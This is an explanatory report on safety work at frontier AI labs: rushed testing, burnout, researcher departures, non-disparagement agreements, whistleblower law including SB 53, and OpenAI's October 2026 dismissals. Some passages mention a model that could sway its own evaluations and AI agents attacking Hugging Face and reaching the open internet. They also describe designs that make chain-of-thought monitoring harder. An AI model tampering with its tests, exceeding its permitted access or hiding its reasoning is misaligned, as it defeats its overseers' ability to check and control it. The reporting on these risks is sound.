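The evidence from 2026 is thinner, and there seems to be no public account from that year that compares testing times as the *Financial Times* did. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published that February, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model "under time pressure" to find faults in the software for the model's own evaluations and to analyse the results. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this opportunity to influence the tests. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. The card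 suggests that time pressure can change how a lab tests a model even if the list of tests stays the same, though it does not establish that the tests were any shorter than before. OpenAI's shorter release intervals also suggest time pressure, but its decision to postpone parts of GPT-6 Astra shows that a launch date can move.

### Launch work and long-term research

Alignment research is easy to postpone because it seldom has a deadline. If a new model behaves strangely ten days before its release, the people best able to explain why may be alignment researchers in the middle of a year-long project. Lending them to the launch team is sensible in any single case, but repeated interruptions delay their research.

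Suppose a lab releases a model every two months and borrows its alignment researchers for launch work in the last three weeks before each release. The researchers lose 18 weeks a year, about a third of their time. They have less than six weeks between periods of launch work, so they can never do a study that needs three months of uninterrupted work. They also lose time recalling where they stopped.

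Leike's complaint in 2024 that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety is the clearest statement from someone who led safety research, though he spoke mainly of priorities and computing power. Other examples come from outside safety. Fortune (2026) described Google's founders as bringing back a "shipping culture", which expects teams to release products quickly. In October 2025 Meta cut 600 jobs in its AI unit, including some at FAIR, its long-established research lab, but spared the new TBD Lab. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, wrote that decisions would need fewer conversations and that each remaining person would be "more load-bearing". A team staffed this way has nobody free for work that may take three years to produce results.

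Launch work can also help research, because people who test a new model before its release are the first to see how it behaves, and what they find may be worth studying for the next year. It is therefore unclear how much long-term safety research the labs lose to launches, and none of them publishes how its safety researchers divide their time.

### Tired people and missed errors

The computer scientist Cal Newport calls long hours of visible activity "pseudo-productivity" because they show time at a desk rather than results. Axios reports that he supports this with examples such as Isaac Newton and Jane Austen, which make it hard to tell how many hours are too many. Studies of factories and hospitals give numbers, though from very different work.

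John Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, analysed records of British munitions workers, mostly women, from the First World War. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Each extra hour beyond that added less, and workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56.

If a 56-hour week produces 100 units of output, the average is 1.79 an hour. If a 70-hour week also produces 100, the average falls by 20% to 1.43, and the last 14 hours add nothing. Even if the longer week produces 105, those 14 hours add an average of only 0.36 units each, a fifth of the 56-hour average. Pencavel also found that output was lower when people worked without a weekly day of rest. Brin's 60 hours would be well past the point where returns began to fall.

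These figures can't simply be applied to an AI lab. The munitions workers did repetitive physical work, whereas a researcher who has one good idea at eleven at night may do more in that hour than in the rest of the week. Mental work might also tire people sooner, but we can't tell from Pencavel's data. If a filter must be ready by Friday, an hour on Thursday night is worth more than an hour the following week, even if the engineer works slowly. A deadline like this can justify a short sprint, but not 70-hour weeks all year.

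For safety work, mistakes may matter more than lost output. A 2004 randomised trial by Landrigan and colleagues, *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units*, compared two schedules for interns, who are doctors in their first year after medical school. The traditional schedule had regular shifts of 24 hours or more and came to roughly 85 hours a week. The new one limited shifts to about 16 hours and came to roughly 65 hours a week. On the traditional schedule, interns made about 36% more serious errors, at 136 per 1,000 days of patient care compared with 100 on the new one. They also made about 57% more serious errors that nobody caught before they reached the patient.

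Interns' weekly hours are close to those at the labs, but the trial shortened the longest shifts as well as the week, so it cannot separate the effect of long weeks from the effect of sleepless nights. Evaluators normally sleep at night and can repeat a test, while an intern's wrong dose may do harm within minutes. However, an intern may notice that a patient is getting sicker, whereas an evaluator who overlooks a dangerous capability gets no such signal until someone uses it.

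An experiment by Davide Fucci and colleagues, *Need for Sleep* (2018), is closer to the labs' work. They gave a programming task to 45 students, some of whom had stayed awake all night before it. The sleepless students' code was about half as good as the others'. The students were novices, and a sleepless night is more extreme than a string of 13-hour days, but the result suggests that fatigue impairs programming too.

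But shorter hours do not always reduce errors. In 2020 Landrigan and colleagues reported on a larger trial in six children's intensive care units. Doctors who did not work 24-hour shifts made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 79 for those who did. The doctors on shorter shifts each had more patients, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. A lab that sent its evaluators home at six without hiring more of them or delaying the launch might get a similar result, because they would have to do the same work in fewer hours.

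The *Journal*'s account of GPT-4o is the closest thing to direct evidence from a frontier lab, and it concerns results that people had no time to check. Nobody has published error rates for safety staff on long and short weeks. A lab could collect them fairly easily by having a second person recheck a sample of evaluations and comparing the mistakes with the hours the first person had worked.

### AI tools and the amount of work

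A Google engineering director once predicted that AI would bring a four-day week by 2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week* reported that in 2026 OpenAI suggested governments encourage employers to try a 32-hour week without cutting pay. According to the former OpenAI employee, the company never tried a 32-hour week itself during their time there.

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying how an American technology company with about 200 employees used AI tools. They published their findings in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. Employees worked faster, but they also took on other people's tasks and worked through more hours of the day, often without being asked. According to Asia Business Daily, constantly reviewing the AI's output was one of the main causes of the extra work. The study covered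 a single company and had no comparison group, so other changes there could explain part of the effect.

Neil Thompson, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the BBC that introducing AI tools and checking their output for errors uses up the time they save. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI productivity paradox* that tasks which used to take six hours could take less than one, but workers did not get the time back. Managers may also want the extra output. TechSpot reported that Meta's chief technology officer told employees to use the time they saved for more work and called a request for extra days off "very dumb".

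The main concern for safety work is the amount of checking required. TweakTown cites Anthropic's statement that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says that expectations rose as well. If people spent the same total time on review, each line would get an eighth of the attention it got before. Anthropic's prospectus gave a 45-fold increase for the third quarter. No one can read 45 times as fast, so AI systems must do most of the checking or it will not get done. The same problem applies to the code for evaluations and safeguards. A safety team that uses AI tools can run many more tests, but its members then have more results to read at the end of an already long day.

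## Why do safety researchers burn out or leave?

Long hours explain only part of the strain that safety researchers describe. Some are afraid of what AI will do. Others are unhappy about something their employer has done, such as taking on military work or putting advertisements in a chatbot. These problems need different remedies. A month off may cure exhaustion, but it won't relieve a researcher's fear of AI, which will be more capable when they return. Moving to another company can end a conflict over values, but does little to help someone who fears what the whole industry is building.

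### Stress at the AI Security Institute and the labs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, often before their release. On 22 September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that several of its employees had taken sick leave because of stress and were receiving counselling. Four people familiar with the matter blamed intensive testing before launches and AI spreading and improving faster than expected, according to *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026), a Korean account of the investigation. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian account, counts these four separately from the sources who described the sick leave, so the total number of sources is unclear.

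According to SBS's *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*, a former AISI researcher said that specialists in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry were especially alarmed because models could now find software flaws that people had missed and generate viruses that do not occur in nature. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* quotes a former employee who saw another cause. In this person's view, people at such organisations believe they are working on the world's most important problem, which can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. Evaluators and managers who believe this will find it hard to stop work at the end of the day.

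AISI has to fit its tests into launch schedules that the companies set. Its own commercial interests can't explain the stress, because it doesn't sell models.

The evidence about the labs themselves is thinner. SBS reports that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar worries, but the only current lab employee it quotes works at DeepMind. This person said that making AI safer felt impossible and that many people were quitting or taking sick leave for their mental health, but gave no number. Some felt they were losing control, and some felt they were building something truly harmful. The employee also mentioned an April staff protest against the use of Google's AI in classified work for the US military, so both fear and a conflict over values were present in the same workplace. SBS, Babel and Kommersant include no reply from AISI or the companies.

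### How common is burnout?

No frontier lab is known to publish figures on burnout or sick leave among its safety staff. The closest substitute is a survey by the team of Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website ClearerThinking. He presented it in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling global problems. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. They worked on AI and other threats to humanity's survival, on animal welfare, or on building the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible.

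Of those who answered, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 59% had some experience of burnout and 54% felt anxiety or worry about their work. About 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

*Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a widely discussed post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same survey and assumes, without checking, that AI safety workers resemble the other respondents. It also includes an AI model's estimate that the field loses 6% to 7% of its total output to poor mental health, with a range of roughly 3% to 13%. The post's author says he only skimmed the model's reasoning. People who were struggling had more reason to fill in the survey, and the results combine AI safety workers with people working on other causes, so they do not provide a burnout rate for the labs.

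One reader of the post doubted that AI risk was the main cause. In a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of mental health concerns related to their work, slightly more than in Greenberg's survey. The reader suspected that people in AI safety blame the weight of their mission because that explanation is flattering, and that long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers might be enough to explain the problem. Another reader objected that academics have worse pay and less job security. A third pointed out that many newcomers to AI safety also live on short fellowships and grants. That insecurity probably doesn't explain much of the stress among senior researchers at the labs, where permanent staff are well paid and in demand.

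The podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, had spoken to therapists who treat people working on existential risks. They described a constant low-level state of emergency, which can lead people to check the news compulsively and feel that it is wrong to stop working. A standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy is to consider the evidence for and against a worry. Greenberg thinks this doesn't help these clients, because they have already studied the evidence and found it alarming. Their fear also makes them work more, since a free evening can look like time taken from preventing a catastrophe. Shorter official hours may do little for someone who thinks this way.

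*What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, another Forum post, describes "a fair amount of burnout" in the summer of 2026 at Constellation, a workspace that many AI safety organisations share. This is one visitor's impression, though it is consistent with the survey.

### Notable departures since 2024

| Name and role | Left | Reason in their own words | Kind of reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
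| Daniel Kokotajlo, researcher on AI progress, OpenAI | April 2024 | "I lost hope that they would act responsibly" | Safety objection | Founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Ilya Sutskever, co-leader of Superalignment, OpenAI | May 2024 | "a project that is very personally meaningful to me" | New venture; no view given on OpenAI's safety work | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
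| Jan Leike, co-leader of Superalignment, OpenAI | May 2024 | "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" | Safety objection | Anthropic |
| John Schulman, co-founder and alignment lead, OpenAI | August 2024 | "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" | Better opportunity | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
| Miles Brundage, head of AGI Readiness, OpenAI | October 2024 | "I want to be less biased" | Other policy objection: limits on publishing | Independent policy work |
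| Lilian Weng, vice-president of research and safety, OpenAI | November 2024 | "I feel ready to reset and explore something new" | Possibly exhaustion | Co-founded Thinking Machines Lab |
| Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research, Anthropic | February 2026 | "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" | Conflict of values, no decision named | Planned to study poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig, researcher, OpenAI | February 2026 | "a potential for manipulating users" | Other policy objection: advertising | Not known |
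| Hieu Pham, engineer, OpenAI | 2026 | Wrote that declining mental health was real and frightening (paraphrase) | Exhaustion | Returned to Vietnam |
| Bilal Chughtai, alignment researcher, Google DeepMind | July 2026 | "we might be running out of time" | Safety objection | Helping more people to work on AI risk |
| Josh Engels, safety researcher, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | "There are no adults in the room" | Safety objection | METR |
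| Jacob Coxon, pre-training researcher, Anthropic | September 2026 | "gambling with our lives" | Safety objection | Not known |
| David Robinson, head of safety transparency, OpenAI | October 2026 | "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" | Safety objection | Not known |

The safety objections have different targets. Kokotajlo had lost faith in OpenAI in particular, which he accused of adopting a "move fast and break things" approach, according to the New York Post (2024). Robinson also blamed OpenAI's culture. The company replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, as Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports. Coxon objected mainly to the race between the labs, but told *WIRED* that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, a remark quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*.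 In a statement largely reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post*, Chughtai wrote that capabilities were improving much faster than the understanding of alignment, but that companies could still navigate AI safely if they coordinated.

In a post quoted in DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’*, Engels wrote that he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He left for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Joe Benton, who had led Anthropic's team studying how people can supervise AI more intelligent than themselves, joined METR at about the same time. According to *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (刘, 2026), Benton said that the public had learned of the Hugging Face attack only because the agents reached the open internet, and that a lab could lose control of a system without anyone outside knowing. He wanted to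 inform people from outside the companies.

News reports such as ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* often group Sharma and Hitzig together because they left in the same week. Hitzig had objected to advertising in ChatGPT. The risk she described, that OpenAI could manipulate its users, concerns the business model more than the safety of the technology. Sharma's letter is harder to classify. The New Indian Express' *AI insiders warn of existential risks and human cost* quotes him as writing that the world was in peril "not just from AI, or bio-weapons" but from a series of connected crises. He also felt called to write. He named no decision by Anthropic, so the quoted passages don't show where the company had failed to follow its values.

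People cite exhaustion less often, perhaps because they would rather not discuss their health in public. Pham is the clearest case. In February he wrote that he finally felt the existential threat from AI (Axios, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026). When he left OpenAI later that year, he wrote that building something extremely intelligent has a price. He was an engineer and may not have been on the safety staff, but his posts suggest that fear and exhaustion can affect the same person. Weng's wish for a "reset" after almost seven years at OpenAI also suggests tiredness, though her announcement did not say so.

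The departures announced in September 2026 were more spread out than they appeared. Chughtai announced his resignation six days after Coxon, but Life.ru's *Эксперт по безопасности ИИ ушёл из Google DeepMind из-за страха за человечество* (2026) reports that he had already left in July. Engels had left three weeks before his post. Coxon may have encouraged both of them to speak, but he didn't cause them to leave.

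### What departures show about a lab

The *Financial Times* counted more than 12 senior researchers who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in two years after raising safety concerns, according to SBS. But people in the technology industry change jobs often. LinkedIn put annual turnover in the software industry at 13.2% in 2017. At that rate, about 92 of the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai found at four labs would leave within two years. The comparison is rough, because the teams were growing and some of the researchers in the *Financial Times* count may not have been safety staff. Still, it suggests that most people who leave say nothing in public.

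The venture capital firm SignalFire published retention estimates for several labs in 2025. They give the share of new employees who were still at the company two years after joining:

| Company or industry | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| Software industry, from LinkedIn's rate | 75% | 13% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
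| Meta | 64% | 20% |

On these figures, Anthropic and DeepMind kept their staff slightly better than an ordinary software company, while OpenAI and Meta did worse. The comparison probably makes the software industry look better than it should, since LinkedIn's rate covers all employees and new ones are usually more likely to leave. The estimates also predate the departures of 2026, include salespeople as well as researchers, and don't separate out safety staff. Kokotajlo estimated that about half of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers had left by August 2024. That would be far above any normal rate, but it is one former employee's count of a small group.

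The number of resignations may understate how worried staff are, because unvested shares can keep unhappy employees in their jobs. Coxon told the BBC that people still at the labs were frightened too (*AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says*, The News International, 2026).

People who publicly explain why they left are not representative of everyone who leaves. Someone who moves for a higher salary has little reason to write an essay about it, and newspapers have little reason to publish it. Some former employees had also signed agreements that restricted what they could say. Contented employees stay and rarely appear in the news. CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (2026) noted Silicon Valley's high turnover but focused on the people who issued warnings.

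Counting resignations over safety concerns could make a careless lab look good, because a company that hires many people who fear AI will probably have more protest resignations than one that hires none. xAI's safety team was probably too small to lose a dozen people. Coxon left the lab he considered the more responsible of the two he knew.

Many leavers also join another frontier lab. Leike and Schulman went from OpenAI to Anthropic, as Coxon had done before his resignation, while Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to lead Preparedness at OpenAI. These moves give some indication of how each person compared the two employers, but they are not a rejection of frontier AI. The departures to METR are closer to a rejection, although METR's staff also work with the labs' models.

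Departures are more informative when several people leave the same team and independently describe the same problem. The end of the Superalignment team fits this pattern better than most cases, because Leike and *Fortune*'s unnamed sources both described a shortage of computing power. Sharma's letter alone is weak evidence about conditions at Anthropic.

### Effects on those who remain

When experienced staff leave, they take knowledge that the company may never have written down. Robinson had worked at OpenAI for more than three years. He led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. His successor can read the reports but won't learn from them which results the team argued about or which promises were hard to keep. If a departing researcher joins another lab, that lab gains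 some of this knowledge, so the loss to the field is smaller than the loss to the team.

Successors also need time to learn. If a new head of evaluations takes six months to become fully effective and leaves after 18, the team has had an experienced leader for only 12 months. New leaders may be less willing to oppose a launch because they don't yet know which colleagues will support them. An outsider can bring useful methods from a previous employer, but the short tenures at Preparedness left little time to apply them. The remaining staff have to take over the work of those who leave, which can exhaust them too.

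Departures can also shift a team's overall opinion even if no member changes their mind. Suppose a safety team has 100 members, of whom 30 think the company is moving too fast and 70 are comfortable with its course. Each year, 25% of the worried members leave, compared with 10% of the others. After three years, about 13 worried members and 51 comfortable ones remain. The worried share has fallen from 30% to 20%, and a manager who asks the team what it thinks will hear fewer objections. Hiring replacements with the original mix of views would weaken the effect, but people who object to the company's course are less likely to apply.

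Nobody has measured this effect at a frontier lab. Public replies to Coxon from Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks show that it has not removed everyone at Anthropic who worries about AI. But a team can still lose the members who think the company should stop, even if those who remain are worried about AI.

### Should a worried researcher stay or leave?

Hubinger is still at Anthropic, as Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* reports. The argument for staying depends mostly on who would replace the person who leaves. Leaving does little harm if an equally capable and outspoken researcher would take the job, but it makes the lab's safety work worse if the post would stay empty or go to someone who rarely objects. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, so a senior one has reason to expect a weaker replacement.

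Access is another reason to stay. An employee can examine a model months before its release and persuade a colleague over lunch to change an experiment. Outside organisations need the company's permission for access, so a researcher who leaves to evaluate models from outside may find that a former employer controls what she can test. According to 刘, METR can examine the strongest internal models of several labs, including their written reasoning. But Novara Media relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI.

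The argument for leaving starts from doubt that employees have much influence. A researcher whose advice the company ignores may do little more than make it look responsible. She might also become less critical without noticing, since her friends work there and much of her wealth may be in its shares. Brundage said he left partly because it was difficult to be impartial. A former employee can also speak more freely. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes a surge in public attention to AI risk after Coxon's post, with chief executives' calls for a slowdown adding to it. Later leavers may get less attention. Robinson opened his essay by admitting that such resignations had become "something of a cliché".

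Whether to leave also depends on the job. Coxon worked on pre-training, which makes models more capable, so his departure may have slowed Anthropic slightly without depriving it of a safety researcher. Engels could continue his work on misalignment at METR. The choice is harder for an interpretability researcher whose experiments need a frontier model and a lot of computing power, because few outside employers can offer both.

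These arguments are weaker for someone who is already burnt out. Greenberg compares such people to Olympic athletes, who need rest even if winning is all they care about. If the employer allows it, a long break may let them do more useful work overall than working through another launch or resigning would.

Safety researchers who stay because they hope to influence the company can check whether they do. Before the next launch, a researcher could write down which test results or broken promises would make her resign. She could also keep a list of her objections and count a year later how many changed a decision. Without such a record, it is easy to keep believing that the next objection will change one.

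## Can employees object without losing their jobs?

Whether a lab can legally fire a safety researcher for objecting to a decision depends heavily on whom the researcher tells. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where most employment is at will, meaning an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason unless the real reason is illegal. An employer cannot legally fire someone for reporting a crime to the authorities, but it generally can for telling a journalist or an outside researcher confidential details about a danger that involves no lawbreaking.

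### Where an employee can take a concern

| Route | What protects the employee in California | What the company may forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | State law, if the report concerns lawbreaking; extra cover for some safety staff | Discussing restricted projects with colleagues who have no access to them |
| Internal hotline | The same laws, plus anonymity | Knowingly false reports |
| Board | Much the same as for a manager | Sending directors material that the employee had no right to open |
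| Regulator | The strongest protection, for suspected lawbreaking and some catastrophic risks | Taking documents unrelated to the report, but not the report itself |
| Outside researchers | Usually only the company's permission | Sharing any confidential information, or using unapproved apps |
| Press | Very little | Sharing any confidential information |

Suppose an evaluator thinks a launch should wait because the model is too good at breaking into networks. Her manager can act fastest but may have made the decision she objects to. A hotline hides her name, though in a small team the details may identify her. Directors can overrule the chief executive, but they learn about the models mostly from executives. A regulator can demand documents but may have no power over a legal launch. Outside researchers would understand her evidence best, but she would risk her job by showing it to them.

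Since 2016, federal trade secret law has let employees disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report suspected lawbreaking. They have no similar right to show it to a nonprofit evaluator.

An unconfirmed report describes a proposal to give OpenAI staff a faster way to raise concerns internally, through an on-call rota of employees with authority to page the chief executive. The rota would help only if somebody noticed the problem. For example, OpenAI says it didn't know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit filed against the company in November 2026.

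### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Vox reported that month that anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred signatories from revealing that it existed. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo said he had given up equity when he left so that he could criticise the company.

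Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature on them. The clause could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never used it, because a former employee with most of their savings in OpenAI equity had good reason not to risk losing it.

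OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees later that month. In July, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements might also have penalised staff for raising concerns with federal regulators, which would be illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley asked for the documents, but his office had not received them by early August, according to the Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to speak to any government agency.

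That same summer, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. It said it had never tied them to vested equity and that the people who had signed were free to raise safety concerns. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised not to use such terms to discourage public warnings about safety.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

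In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Several of them were still at OpenAI and signed anonymously because they feared reprisals, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024). The signatories argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that special corporate structures would not change this, as NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported. They asked the companies for four commitments:

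- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let current and former employees discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

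OpenAI had partly met the first request before the letter appeared. It also had an anonymous hotline, but the signatories wanted one that reached people outside the company. The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would judge whether the other channels had failed. A researcher who lost an argument fairly might still believe the channels had failed and publish confidential information, which can't be undone.

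### Which companies publish a policy

OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its whistleblowing policy in full.

Other companies had published parts of their rules. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy let staff report breaches of that policy anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about the officer could go to the board. xAI's framework of August 2025 mentions protection for employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, which would leave out slower dangers. Google and Meta publish general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation, but they wrote these for misconduct such as bribery or harassment, so the codes would give little help to an employee who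 thinks a lawful launch is too risky.

### What the law covers

Legislators usually write whistleblower laws to help enforce other laws. California's general statute protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that someone is breaking a law and who report it to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority to address it. This works well for fraud or toxic waste, which detailed rules cover. But few laws limit how dangerous an AI model may be, so an employee who correctly identifies a serious danger may have no violation to report.

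Anthropic's staff gained some protection when the company listed its shares. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, which could include misleading investors about safety.

#### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It protects some reports of danger even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must be specific and substantial and come from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

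Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents have this protection. That probably includes an evaluator but not an engineer who noticed the same problem while working on the sales website. The law also protects only reports made inside the company or to the authorities.

SB 53 also helps other staff indirectly. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking the framework is a violation of the law that any employee can report under California's general whistleblower statute. However, if a company weakens its framework, its staff have fewer violations to report.

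Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Directors and officers must receive quarterly summaries, and employees must acknowledge a yearly notice of their rights, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). If a report accuses a director or officer, the company does not have to share it with that person, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover attorney's fees.

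California's legislature weakened SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing the bill. Amendments removed contractors from coverage and cut the law's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. One critic quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* said the law had been "winnowed down" to certain people and certain threats. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, was more favourable but still found the result mixed.

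#### Federal and European rules

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security. In January 2026, CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* described the federal proposals as stalled.

The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees as well as staff. It can also protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public faces an imminent danger. But the report must concern a suspected breach of EU law. British law, which applies to DeepMind's London staff, is broader in one respect because it covers reports that somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if the cause is legal.

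### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

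All three had warned that people were losing the ability to monitor AI models. Current models write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and staff can read it for signs of bad intent. A newer design lets a model compute for longer between written steps, which may leave less to read.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used such a technique, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes what followed. OpenAI suspected the three of passing model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted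 messaging app, to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

#### The two accounts

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a later statement, printed by Financial Express, it said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, but did not say what the breach was. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had not approved Signal but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

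The researchers say that OpenAI gave them different reasons and put nothing in writing:

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to end it, and reported the mistake within minutes |

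In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of the leak. They said the leak had damaged their effort to get the labs to agree on limits to such designs. Greenblatt also denied leaking confidential information to The Information. Balesni said the reasons given for the dismissals were a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

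Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three after a leak investigation, that Korbak's work included contact with METR, that he used Signal, or that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. OpenAI told the *Journal* it had no problem with Wang's access itself, which makes its objection to her conduct harder to understand.

#### What the evidence supports

OpenAI had tolerated a lot of open criticism before the dismissals. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported that Balesni had written on X that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. It also reported that Korbak had written there that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad to be allowed to say it. This makes it less likely that OpenAI dismissed them simply for speaking in public. The researchers' suspicion is still reasonable, because all three were prominent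 internal advocates and none received a written explanation. But a leak investigation would naturally start with the people who talked most to outsiders, so their prominence fits either account. The deleted messages might have settled part of the dispute.

*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo, 2024) reported a similar, earlier case in which OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner later said the real reason he was fired was a memo he had sent to the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

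The three dismissed OpenAI employees may have no legal claim as whistleblowers even if their account is true. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations. He thought there probably shouldn't be one, but added that this did not make the dismissals right. Reporting the problem to California's attorney general might not have protected them either, because a design that makes reasoning harder to read is legal and would be difficult to tie to one incident with more than 50 victims.

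Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. This is second-hand, but staff could be afraid even if OpenAI has told the truth. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that staff can't check the company's account and that a company guilty of retaliation would have a strong reason to deny it.

### Confidentiality and outside scrutiny

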